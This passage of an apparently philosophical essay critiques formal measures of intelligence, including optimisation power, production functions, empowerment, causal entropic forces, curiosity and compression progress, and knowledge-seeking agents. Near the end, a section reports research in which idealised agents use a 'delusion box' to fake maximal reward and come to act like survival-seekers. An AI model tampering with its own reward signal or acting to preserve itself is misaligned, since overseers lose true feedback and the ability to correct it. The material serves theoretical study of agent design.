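The two conditions also help with an objection from Hanson and others that wealth and power let people achieve unlikely things too. One commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the world much further than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. If the money counts as a resource, his efficiency is poor, and his success won't carry over to problems that money can't solve. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions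 of people regard his government as legitimate. This case is harder to correct for, because it isn't obvious how to measure legitimacy as a resource.

Dividing the score by the resources used causes problems even when the resource is easy to count. In a large space of outcomes, a system that guesses at random and keeps its best guess scores about 1.4 bits on average with one guess, about 11 with a thousand, and about 21 with a million. The score per guess is therefore highest for a system that guesses only once. A monist who maximised this ratio would prefer that system to any that searched longer in the same way and found something better.

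### Hanson's production function

Hanson thought dividing by resources made little sense and suggested using a production function from economics, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. A farm's wheat harvest, for example, depends on land, labour, fertiliser and the farmer's skill. One can then ask how much the harvest would grow if the farmer had one more worker, or the same workers and more skill.

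One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows the advantage. One mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion computing operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Dividing bits by operations gives both the same score, 40 bits per trillion. But suppose we swap their budgets, and the first mind gets only 45 bits from two trillion operations, while the second gets only 25 from one trillion. The first mind is then better when computing power is scarce, and the second is better when it is plentiful. A production function would record this difference, which is lost in the ratio.

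Hanson didn't claim to have solved the problem. He says it is hard even to study how people's output varies with IQ when their other circumstances are similar, which researchers have done. For arbitrary systems, researchers would have to group very different tasks and inputs into comparable kinds and decide which of a system's features count as its intelligence.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that his division was "handwaving" to convey that resources matter. He suggests we may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked. He doubts that production functions can measure intelligence, because they work best for goods that come in interchangeable units, and two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Economists compare unlike goods by their market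 prices, but people have to set those prices, and a society with stupid hedge funds will value goods badly.

The proposal is a good way to measure what intelligence contributes to an economy. It is less useful to a monist, because it treats intelligence as an input. Someone must first decide what counts as output, and intelligence then matters for how much of that output it adds.

### Land's local order

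All of these proposals require knowing what a system prefers or produces. Nick Land, who also argues that intelligence is its own purpose, gives a definition that seems to avoid this. He says that intelligence solves problems by guiding behaviour to produce "local extropy". Extropy is the opposite of entropy, so this means an increase of order in one place, whatever happens elsewhere. He treats avoiding probable outcomes as the sign of intelligence. Taylor's *Book review* of *Xenosystems* (2024) explains that Land also expects feedback, meaning that the system corrects its behaviour according to how well it is doing.

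A refrigerator passes this test. It lowers the entropy of its contents by pumping heat into the kitchen, and its thermostat corrects it whenever it gets too warm. Without it, the contents would almost certainly be at room temperature. Land could accept that a refrigerator is slightly intelligent, but the amounts are harder to accept. Cooling a litre of water from 20 °C to 5 °C lowers its entropy by about 220 joules per kelvin, or roughly 2 × 10^25 bits. The text of a novel takes up a few million bits, so by this count cooling the water produces more order than writing a billion billion novels.

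A growing crystal is harder to classify. When a litre of water freezes, its entropy falls more than five times as far as it did in the refrigerator, and its molecules form a regular lattice. Nothing corrects the crystal's behaviour, so Land's feedback condition excludes it. If ice doesn't count as an improbable outcome because water below its freezing point usually freezes, then neither does cold milk in a working refrigerator or a good mathematician's proof of an easy theorem. The milk and the proof are improbable only compared with a world that lacks the refrigerator or the mathematician, so Land needs a baseline as much as Yudkowsky does.

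Taylor thinks feedback is probably necessary for high intelligence but not sufficient. Land also writes of "self-sustaining improbability", a condition that would exclude a refrigerator, which doesn't repair itself or find its own electricity. But bacteria do the equivalent of both, so a monist who used this condition would still value them.

A better measure of order might help. The technology writer Kevin Kelly treats extropy as something very like information in his Technium essay *Extropy*. He says thermodynamics is good enough for simple physical systems, but we lack useful measures for "cucumbers, brains, books, and self-driving trucks".

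*Measuring Optimization Power* suggests measuring order relative to our preferences, so that novels count for more than cold water. Suppose a switch will save the world in one position and destroy it in the other, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of disorder from the switch, but the second law of thermodynamics requires that at least as much disorder go somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Total disorder has not fallen. But we care about the switch and not about the photon, so the world has become more ordered relative to our preferences.

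That seems right, but it brings back the preferences that Land's definition seemed to avoid. If all order counts equally, the future that looks most intelligent is an enormous, nearly perfect crystal kept close to absolute zero by refrigeration equipment. To avoid that result, Land has to say which kinds of order count.

### Taylor's definition by useful goals

Jessica Taylor proposes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring energy and developing technology. She wants to avoid judging every agent by the same fixed aim. It would be silly to call a paperclip maximiser stupid because it makes hardly any staples, and she thinks a measure based on reward has a similar fault, because it can't be used to identify an agent that is very good at achieving something other than reward. A competent paperclip maker and a competent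 staple maker would both learn to harness the energy of stars, so her definition lets us compare them by how well they do it.

The words "tends to" allow for good strategies that fail through bad luck. Like Legg and Hutter, Taylor would judge an agent across many situations. This also helps with the village idiot, who would do badly wherever he didn't happen to know the password. But someone again has to choose the situations and their weights.

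She calls the definition rough, partly because it may depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's picture of an agent with a utility function, which real minds may not fit. She also notes that an agent's final goal can affect its score. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible won't gather much energy, and a very impatient one will neglect long investments. Bostrom allowed for exceptions like these to his thesis, but they are a bigger problem for the definition, which would rate a brilliant hermit with few needs as unintelligent.

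One commenter objected that Taylor had stated a theorem and called it a definition. He said that intelligence is a property of an agent playing any game, whereas convergent goals appear only in games with several turns. Someone who has to answer a single arithmetic question gains nothing by acquiring a power station first. He thought one should define intelligence independently of these goals, then prove that intelligent agents will seek resources when they have time to use them.

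Taylor replied that the most important cases, such as an AI inventing new technology, do take many turns. One could measure accuracy on single questions, but then a system that deliberately gave wrong answers would count as unintelligent, and she wants a measure that recognises capable systems whose aims differ from ours. That is a good reason to want something like her definition, but the commenter is right that it has a drawback. "Intelligent agents tend to acquire resources" was supposed to be a substantive prediction, and her definition makes it true by the meaning of the words. The prediction is also disputed. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions arguments for AI danger that rely on the idea that power is a convergent goal. If he is right, there is less reason to treat the pursuit of power as a sign of intelligence in general.

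A pure hoarder is an agent that gathers as much energy as it can and spends it only on gathering and guarding more. It will score higher than an equally skilful agent that spends a tenth of its income on hospitals, paperclips or music, because it has more energy left to invest and so will be ahead on nearly every convergent goal. The hoarder wouldn't be stupid, since collecting stars while fending off rivals takes a great deal of science and planning, but it would never use the means it collects for any other end. This isn't a serious problem for Taylor, because she offers the definition as a measure of capability and doesn't say that a higher score makes a better world. A monist who adopted the definition, however, would have to say that the second agent loses something of value whenever it spends energy on music.

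*Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information* has a definition of intelligence that requires a system to put the energy it captures into "goal-relevant work". If an agent's goal is to hoard energy, then gathering more of it is goal-relevant work, so the condition excludes the hoarder only if someone rules that hoarding isn't a proper goal.

### Prediction and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later defined intelligence as whatever does the work of prediction and steering, regardless of what it is made of. Prediction is anticipating what will happen, and steering is bringing about one outcome rather than another. Their examples include the stock market, which predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers the board towards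 checkmate.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction has an essentially objective score, and they explain it by imagining how to train an AI. Suppose the AI must assign probabilities to the possible colours of the sky, and its score is the probability it gave to the right answer. If its actual estimate is 80% for blue and 20% for one other colour, reporting those probabilities gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (They give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Reporting 100% for blue gives an average of 0.8, so the AI will learn to exaggerate.

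Scoring a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome removes the temptation to exaggerate. With base-2 logarithms, a forecaster who is 80% sure scores about −0.72 on average by reporting 80% and about −1.34 by reporting 99%, while reporting certainty risks an infinite loss. Other rules also encourage honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the logarithm gives the same total whether one asks about the sky's colour and the ground's wetness together or separately.

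Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction and steering differ in whether skilled systems come to agree. Good predictors with the same information do, because there is only one reality to check against. Any two of them will expect the sky outside a window to be blue, grey or black. But systems that steer equally well can pursue different goals, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. Judging how well a system steers therefore requires knowing what it wants. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza shows that Alice steered badly and Bob steered well.

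Skill at steering can be at least partly objective. A driving instructor could test students by naming destinations and seeing who arrives. But a high mark on that test would not indicate where a driver will go afterwards. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the monist has to rank equally skilled minds equally, whether they use their skill to heal or to harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superhuman predictor could do without steering, so she may not be able to drop steering and keep only prediction, which seems to need no destination. To predict the physical world well, the predictor would have to develop theories, design experiments and change its plans if it found halfway through that it needed stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. The scoring rule also doesn't specify what the predictor should predict, so she would still face Socrates's question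 of what the knowledge should be about.

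## Measures of how many options a system keeps open

Some researchers have tried to avoid specifying a destination for steering or a target for prediction by scoring how many different futures are open to a system. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is useful to be prepared. Most people would also rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned, whatever they plan to do next. Anyone who holds that intelligence is the only ultimate value needs a way to rank situations without choosing a goal, and a formula for this preference would provide one.

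### A force towards open futures

The physicist Alex Wissner-Gross conjectured that intelligent behaviour in general comes from an agent's effort to keep its future freedom of action, as Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* put it. The mathematics is in Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*. It builds on a familiar idea in physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer count paths instead of arrangements, where a path is one way the system could develop between now and some later time. Their force is:

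F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

X is a possible present state of the system, and X₀ is its actual state. τ (tau) is how far ahead the paths run. S_c is the causal path entropy, which measures how diverse the paths from X are, and ∇S_c points in the direction in which that diversity rises fastest. T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the push. The path entropy is:

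S_c(X, τ) = −k_B Σ P(path | X) ln P(path | X)

The sum runs over all paths of duration τ that start from X, though strictly it is an integral because paths vary continuously. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, gives the entropy physical units. If one position has eight equally likely paths and its neighbour has two, their path entropies are about 2.08 k_B and 0.69 k_B, so the force pushes towards the position with eight. The force disappears if τ shrinks to zero, if the dynamics are the same at every position, or if nothing in the system or its surroundings is random.

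Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In one, a particle in a box moved to the centre, as far as possible from the walls. In another, a cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. An upright pole can fall to any other angle with little force.

The other two simulations imitate experiments on animals. In the tool puzzle, a large disc stands for the animal, and a small disc sits in a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disc knocked another small disc into the tube, which freed the one inside. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments could each push on a handle at one end of a string. They lined up and pushed down together, which brought an object within reach of both.

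Wissner-Gross and Freer set up the puzzles, although they did not program the discs to fetch anything. They chose the sizes of the tube and the discs, and set the masses and drag forces so that pulling together moved the object much more strongly than pulling alone. They also staggered the starting positions so that the discs had to coordinate their timing. Interesting behaviour appeared only with suitable settings. For the pole, the force had to be strong enough to lift it, and τ had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

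The biggest advantage built into the simulation was foresight. The force on the discs depends on possible future paths, which the computer calculates from the simulation's laws of motion. This removed the need to learn how tubes and strings behave, which is a large part of what makes such puzzles hard for a crow.

### The critics

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernie Davis attacked the work in the *New Yorker*. The science writer Philip Ball, who had defended it, reconsidered on his blog in *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013). He reports that one of their objections was that the physics is made up, since real particles don't obviously behave like this. Ball replied that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under an invented law. Davis thought the disagreement was partly between disciplines. He said physicists may be charmed by a short equation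 that produces a rough likeness of intelligence, but psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care very little about brevity.

Ball came to share their scepticism about a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica. The video claimed the software could earn money trading stocks without being told to, but Ball couldn't tell whether it had made money or only done well in a simple simulation.

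Wissner-Gross told *Quanta Magazine*, for *How Life and Death Spring From Disorder* (2017), that he was looking for a "practical, biologically plausible, mechanism" for the force. His paper with Freer had already suggested that an agent could gain foresight by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world. This would work for an animal or a machine with a good enough model, but much of its intelligence would then lie in learning the model, which the formula doesn't cover.

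Hilbert Kappen, of Radboud University, raised a more damaging objection in *Comment* (2013), arguing that the force in these simulations should be zero. If time advances in steps and each state depends only on the one before, the path entropy is the sum of the randomness added at each step. The noise in the simulations is equally strong everywhere, so every starting point has the same path entropy and no direction leads to more of it. For example, if a particle gets a random kick to the left or right every second, there are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely sequences of kicks after ten seconds. The number is the same whether the particle starts in the middle of the box or beside a wall, because an elastic wall reflects paths without removing any.

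Kappen considers some possible answers to this objection. Walls that absorbed particles would reduce the path entropy nearby, but then the effect would come entirely from the walls, and the published examples use elastic ones. If time is continuous, the path entropy is infinite. One could replace it with a comparison between the system's motion and some reference motion, which might produce the reported force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference. Finally, the argument can fail if parts of the system are hidden. Kappen grants that this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the box or the pole.

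His calculation also shows that a monist who valued path entropy itself would be committed to valuing noise, because the entropy added at each step rises with the strength of the noise. Quadrupling the variance of a one-dimensional kick adds as much entropy as one more coin toss. When the noise varies from place to place, path entropy tends to be highest where motion is most random. A cork in a storm has high path entropy even though it has no control over which path it takes.

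### Empowerment

Empowerment avoids this problem, because it counts only the differences that an agent's own actions make. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, introduced it in 2005. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Players of the board game Othello discovered something similar when they found that it usually helps to have more legal moves. The formula is:

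E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what its sensors register afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, including ways it would never use. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, which for a telephone line is the most information a caller can reliably send. Here the agent in effect sends information to itself, through its actions, and receives it a moment later through its sensors.

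If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can reach and tell apart. For example, a robot on a five-by-five grid might be able to move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put, each turn. From the centre it can reach 5 squares in one turn, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. From a corner it can reach only 3, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In two turns it can reach 13 squares from the centre (3.70 bits) and 6 from a corner (2.58 bits).

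If the floor is so slippery that every action, including staying put, sends the robot from the centre to one of the five squares at random, H(S) is still 2.32 bits. But H(S | A) is also 2.32 bits, so empowerment falls to zero.

The score also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and his co-authors tested this by evolving simulated bodies in a grid world with a signal at its centre. In one experiment the sensor had only 16 possible readings, so no body could score more than log₂ 16 = 4 bits, however well it moved. Far from the signal, the agent evolved just two or three kinds of move, since any others made no difference to the readings. Someone therefore has to choose which outcomes count as different, even though no one has to choose a goal. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by using a sensor to select which parts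 of the future state the agent seeks to control.

### A thousand switches

An agent that can set 1,000 independent switches at once and see the result can reach 2^1,000 settings, so it scores 1,000 bits, even if the switches aren't connected to anything. It needs no memory, foresight or understanding to get this score, and another 1,000 switches would double it.

Klyubin and his co-authors describe a similar case. They remark that if an animal living in total darkness could produce a flash of light and see it, maximising empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was useful.

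The panel also makes prison score higher than freedom. A prisoner released onto an open grid could reach 20,201 squares within 100 moves, which is 14.3 bits if we count only his position. If he stayed in his cell with the panel, he would score 1,000 bits.

The obvious defence is that empowerment comes with a condition. Klyubin and colleagues summarise it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and a cell and the open air differ in many other ways. This is sensible advice for an animal or a robot. But a monist who equates value with empowerment can't use the condition, because on her view there is nothing else of value to hold equal.

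### Options that nobody uses

Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures what an agent could do, which may be very different from what it does. On the five-by-five grid, a robot that maximises its two-turn empowerment goes to the centre and stays there, because every other square has a lower score. It won't go to a corner even if someone wants it there. Salge and colleagues give this as a clear reason against using empowerment for some tasks, because an agent that maximises it won't seek a goal that leaves it with few options.

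A person who cared only about empowerment would behave oddly: he would own a corkscrew and never use it. Suppose the only thing that counts is whether a bottle of wine is sealed or open. With a corkscrew and a sealed bottle, he can choose which it will be a minute from now, so he has 1 bit of empowerment. Once he opens the bottle, it stays open whatever he does, and he has 0 bits. He would therefore treat every use of his means as a loss, as an agent that hoards energy does.

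A monist might reply, correctly, that some people value freedom of choice for its own sake and would mind losing even options they never meant to take. But they usually mind losing some options more than others. Losing the ability to leave the country is worse than losing one of 1,000 idle switches, and the formula can't capture that difference.

### Recent versions

Researchers have lately revived empowerment as an objective for AI systems, and several of their changes bear on these two cases.

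One change is to measure the influence an agent actually has. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) defines "effective empowerment" as an average over the situations an agent encounters while following its own policy. This fixes the problem of the idle robot, which would score zero because its actions never vary and so carry no information. But an agent that flipped all 1,000 switches at random would still score 1,000 bits a turn. And an agent that always made the one best move in each situation would score zero, because its actions would carry no more information than the idle robot's.

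Having a goal also lowers an agent's score under the older definition. *Active Inference* (2026) points out that once an agent chooses actions to serve an objective, its possible ways of acting diminish, "and empowerment with them". The same paper distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. A measure based on beliefs would give a lower score to an agent that didn't know its switches worked, and full marks to one that wrongly believed its broken switches worked.

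*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes another change, which is to measure empowerment per joule. A panel that wastes energy would then score lower, though an engineer could raise its score by fitting switches that use less energy.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that channel capacity ignores people's limited reasoning, whether they attain their goals, and how to combine the scores of several people. It proposes an objective based on a model of how humans behave. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that the formula for empowerment contains no goal, and tries to connect empowerment with people's power to get what they want. An objective along these lines could give a low score to the panel, because its settings serve nobody's purposes, and could lower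 the score of an agent that never used its options, but it would do so by reintroducing the goals that empowerment was supposed to do without.

The most practical proposal lets the user set the goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without having it guess what the programmer is trying to build. The assistant writes the longest continuation that is sufficiently predictable under a language model, then stops, so the programmer skips the boilerplate but still makes the design decisions. Because she wants to finish a program, unused options are less of a concern, and options are valuable only as a means to that end.

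## Measures of prediction, compression and curiosity

A measure could score how well a system understands the world, without considering goals or options. Yudkowsky and Soares's scoring rule for prediction leaves open what a system should predict. The simplest answer is whatever its senses will register next. Several proposals start from this answer, and each is meant to fix a fault in another.

### The dark room

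Suppose an agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It could study the world until very little surprises it, or shut itself in a dark, silent room and be right every time with almost no effort.

This dark-room problem began as an objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of the brain in which living things act to keep their surprise low. The surprise of an observation *s* is −log P(*s* | *m*), where *m* is the creature's model of the world, so the less probable an observation is under the model, the more surprising it is. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Critics asked why animals play and explore when they could find a dark corner and stay there.

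Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debate this as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on the model as well as on the senses. A dark room minimises H(*s*), the variety of sensory signals, but organisms minimise H(*s* | *m*), the average surprise of those signals given their model, which includes whatever evolution has built into their bodies and brains. People have evolved to expect a varied world, so a long stay in the dark would surprise them greatly. Animals that live in caves have evolved to expect the dark.

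This is a good defence of a theory about animals, but Thornton objects that it makes the theory nearly true by definition, since almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some model. (Hanson made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's measure, that any behaviour optimises some preferences.) Thornton imagines four robot cameramen at a football ground. All of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. The second finds blobs normal and does nothing. The third expects to see checks, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

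Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot whose model gives the lowest average surprise in its environment. The philosopher Clark doubts that there is always a single best model, since a forest contains many kinds of animal, each adapted in its own way.

The problem for the monist is that someone or something has to supply the expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* attributes the escape from the dark room to "prior preferences", which lead a creature to act to get the observations it expects. On this account, a human will leave the room, though a bat might not. These preferences function much like goals. If an engineer gave a superintelligence the expectations of a cave beetle, it would score very well by sitting in the dark.

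The reply also does not explain why an animal would explore unfamiliar places. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats that as a separate question.

### The noisy television

One way to encourage exploration is to reward surprise instead of penalizing it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried this in 1990. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he recalls that a neural network predicted the agent's inputs, and the agent earned a reward proportional to the network's errors. He assumed, optimistically, that the network would improve wherever its errors were large.

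Rewarding surprise can work well. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with surprise as the only reward. With one way of encoding the screen, the agents scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the more bricks it hits in a row, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes, so the agent kept the ball in play. It also avoided dying, because a new game starts with the familiar full wall. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator.

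Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well in games partly because designers arrange for good play to lead to new sights. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than agents that played at random.

Burda and colleagues then tested a well-known thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room farthest from the start. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. An agent could never learn to predict the next channel, so switching always brought more reward. The television slowed learning drastically, though in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

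Even a perfect model can't predict a truly random observation, and its average surprise equals the observation's entropy. An agent that maximises surprise will therefore seek out the most random thing it can find, such as a television showing static. Kappen's calculation raised the same problem for path entropy. The television's output doesn't have to be truly random, because a predictor too weak to find the pattern will be wrong just as often.

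Researchers have proposed many remedies since 2018, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration despite such distractions as an open problem. Its method rewards an agent for getting better at prediction, partly because people seem to monitor their progress when they explore. An agent can't get better at predicting static, so it should get no reward for watching it. Schmidhuber had already switched to rewarding improvement in 1991, before the maze experiment.

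### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later expressed this idea in terms of compression. A program that predicts most of the data correctly can compress it, because someone can store the program and a list of its mistakes instead of the data itself. Newton's law of gravity compresses a huge number of observations of falling apples and other objects. Einstein's theory compresses them further, because it also explains many of the cases where Newton's predictions were slightly wrong.

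Let C(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits it takes to store a history *h* using compressor *p*. The history contains everything the agent has observed and done. If the agent has compressor *p*(*t*) at time *t* and *p*(*t* + 1) one step later, its reward is:

r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h(≤ t + 1)) − C(p(t + 1), h(≤ t + 1))

Both terms use the same history, up to time *t* + 1, so the reward is the number of bits the new compressor saves. If each compressor compressed only the history available at its own time, new data could hide the improvement. The history's Kolmogorov complexity limits how far C can fall.

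Consider a learner that can already recognise a constant stream of digits but not a repeating one. It might watch a stream of zeros, a series of fair coin flips, or a block of ten random-looking digits that repeats forever:

| Stream | Correct predictions | Surprise per digit | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 100% | 0 bits | None |
| Coin flips | 50% | 1 bit | None |
| Repeating block | About 50%, then 100% | About 1 bit, then 0 | A burst when the learner finds the pattern, then none |

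Suppose the learner has stored 200 digits of the repeating block at one bit each when it notices the repetition. It can now store the block in 10 bits and an instruction to repeat it in, say, 20 more, which saves 170 bits. Later digits fit the pattern and bring no further compression progress. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would choose the zeros, and one rewarded for surprise would choose the coin flips. An agent rewarded for compression progress would watch the block until it had learned the pattern, then look for something else.

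Schmidhuber thinks this explains much of human taste. People don't want to hear a song eleven times in a row, or one so strange that it sounds like noise. They prefer a song with a pattern they are just beginning to grasp. On his account, observers find data beautiful when they can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. He also mentions the "idiotic grin" he saw in the mirror whenever he made progress at juggling. These examples are appealing but anecdotal, and he proposes experiments to test whether people find things most rewarding when their predictions are improving fastest.

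The formula is an odd measure of intelligence because it can score a slow learner above a quick one. A quick learner who spots the repeating block after 40 digits saves 10 bits, while a slow one who takes 1,000 digits saves 970. Over a lifetime, a learner's total reward is its total surprise at new data, measured in bits, minus the number of bits it still needs at the end to store its history. So if two learners see the same data and end with equally good compressors, the one that predicted worse along the way scores higher.

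This matters little in Schmidhuber's design, where the agent can't get more reward by being deliberately slow, because it only chooses actions and a separate program improves the compressor. But a monist who used lifetime compression progress to decide which minds should exist would have to prefer the slow learner.

Forgetting things to learn them again wouldn't help, at least if the agent keeps its full history, as Schmidhuber recommends, because damaging the compressor would lose as many bits as repairing it would regain.

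### Agents that seek knowledge

The compression formula was meant for learners with limited computing power. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an idealised agent without that limit, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. He offered it as a new model of intelligence that needs no teacher and no "arbitrary rewards". It may be the formal model closest to valuing intelligence for its own sake, because the agent has no goal beyond finding out what kind of world it is in.

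The agent weighs possible environments much as AIXI does, but its utility is:

u(h) = −ρ(h)

Here ρ(h) is the total weight of the environments still consistent with the history *h*, so the agent does better by ruling environments out. Suppose there are eight possible environments with equal weights that add up to 1. A test that would give the same result in all eight leaves the total at 1, so the agent gains nothing from it. The agent also gains nothing from sitting in the dark if the dark would look the same in every environment. A test that splits the environments evenly reduces the total to 1/2, and two more such tests leave only the true environment, with a weight of 1/8.

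This works well if environments are deterministic, so that the same actions always produce the same observations. If chance is involved, every coin toss makes the history less probable, even when it gives no information about which environment is the true one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, explains that noise then distracts such an agent, so the television problem returns.

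Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, developed a version that avoids this. The agent maximises how much it expects its beliefs to change:

Expected information gain = Σ P(o) Σ w(ν | o) log₂ [w(ν | o) / w(ν)]

The outer sum runs over the possible observations *o*, and the inner one over the possible environments ν. The agent's degree of belief in ν is w(ν) before the observation and w(ν | o) after it.

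Suppose the agent can toss either of two coins. It knows that coin A is fair, but coin B is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. A toss of A brings 1 bit of surprise. A toss of B has a 75% chance of landing heads and brings 0.81 bits of surprise on average. An agent that maximizes surprise will therefore prefer A, although it learns nothing from tossing it. A toss of B has an expected information gain of 0.31 bits, because tails would prove that B is fair and heads would make it more likely that B has two heads. The improved agent tosses B until it is practically certain whether B is fair, and after that it has almost nothing to gain from tossing either coin.

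Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which is an advantage over some other explorers. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. They prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

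Nobody could run a knowledge-seeking agent exactly. But *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that if the agent has a finite lifetime, a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on a nearly optimal policy, though nobody could tell when it had settled.

### Four agents and a delusion box

An agent that can change the world can usually change what reaches its sensors too. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what four idealised agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that sits between the agent and the world. The box runs any program the agent gives it and can replace the agent's observations.

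- The reinforcement-learning agent wants reward, which arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the maximum reward forever.
- The goal-seeking agent wants observations that indicate it has reached its goal. It programs the box to show them if that is quicker than reaching the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show something predictable, and so builds its own dark room.
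- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out environments. It doesn't keep using the box, because the box only shows what the agent has told it to show, while blocking the view of a world that the agent could learn from.

Ring and Orseau calculate that a reinforcement-learning agent expecting an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

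They argue for these results but don't claim to prove them rigorously. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers an ideal version that already knows how its environment will respond, and they expect that an agent still learning about its environment would behave similarly. The argument also uses Orseau's original formula, so a box that could generate true randomness might still attract the agent.

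Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agents' code. Under certain conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to survive, because it will have maximum reward as long as it can keep the box running. The prediction-seeker must look at the world to avoid danger, but looking leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also protects itself, but only so that it can go on learning. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

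Knowledge was the only one of the four aims that the box couldn't fake, which a monist could find encouraging. But agents with other aims can also resist the box if those aims are defined differently. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard recommends basing an agent's utility on its model of the environment. Someone who cares about her health, for example, won't think that a box showing her good test results has cured her. A paperclip maximiser that cared about actual paperclips could refuse the box for the same reason, so refusing it doesn't show that a goal is worth having.

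### Easy puzzles and finished minds

A mind that wanted as much compression progress as possible could make puzzles for itself. It could choose a 20-bit program at random without learning which one it was, have it print a million random-looking bits, and then search for the program. The search is easy because there are only about a million candidates, and each solution saves nearly a million bits, which may be far more than a mathematician saves by spending ten years on a deep theorem. When the mind runs out of 20-bit programs, it can move on to 21-bit ones.

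The formula does not penalise puzzles for being easy or pointless. In fact, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) describes the curiosity drive as a search for patterns that are unknown but "quickly learnable".

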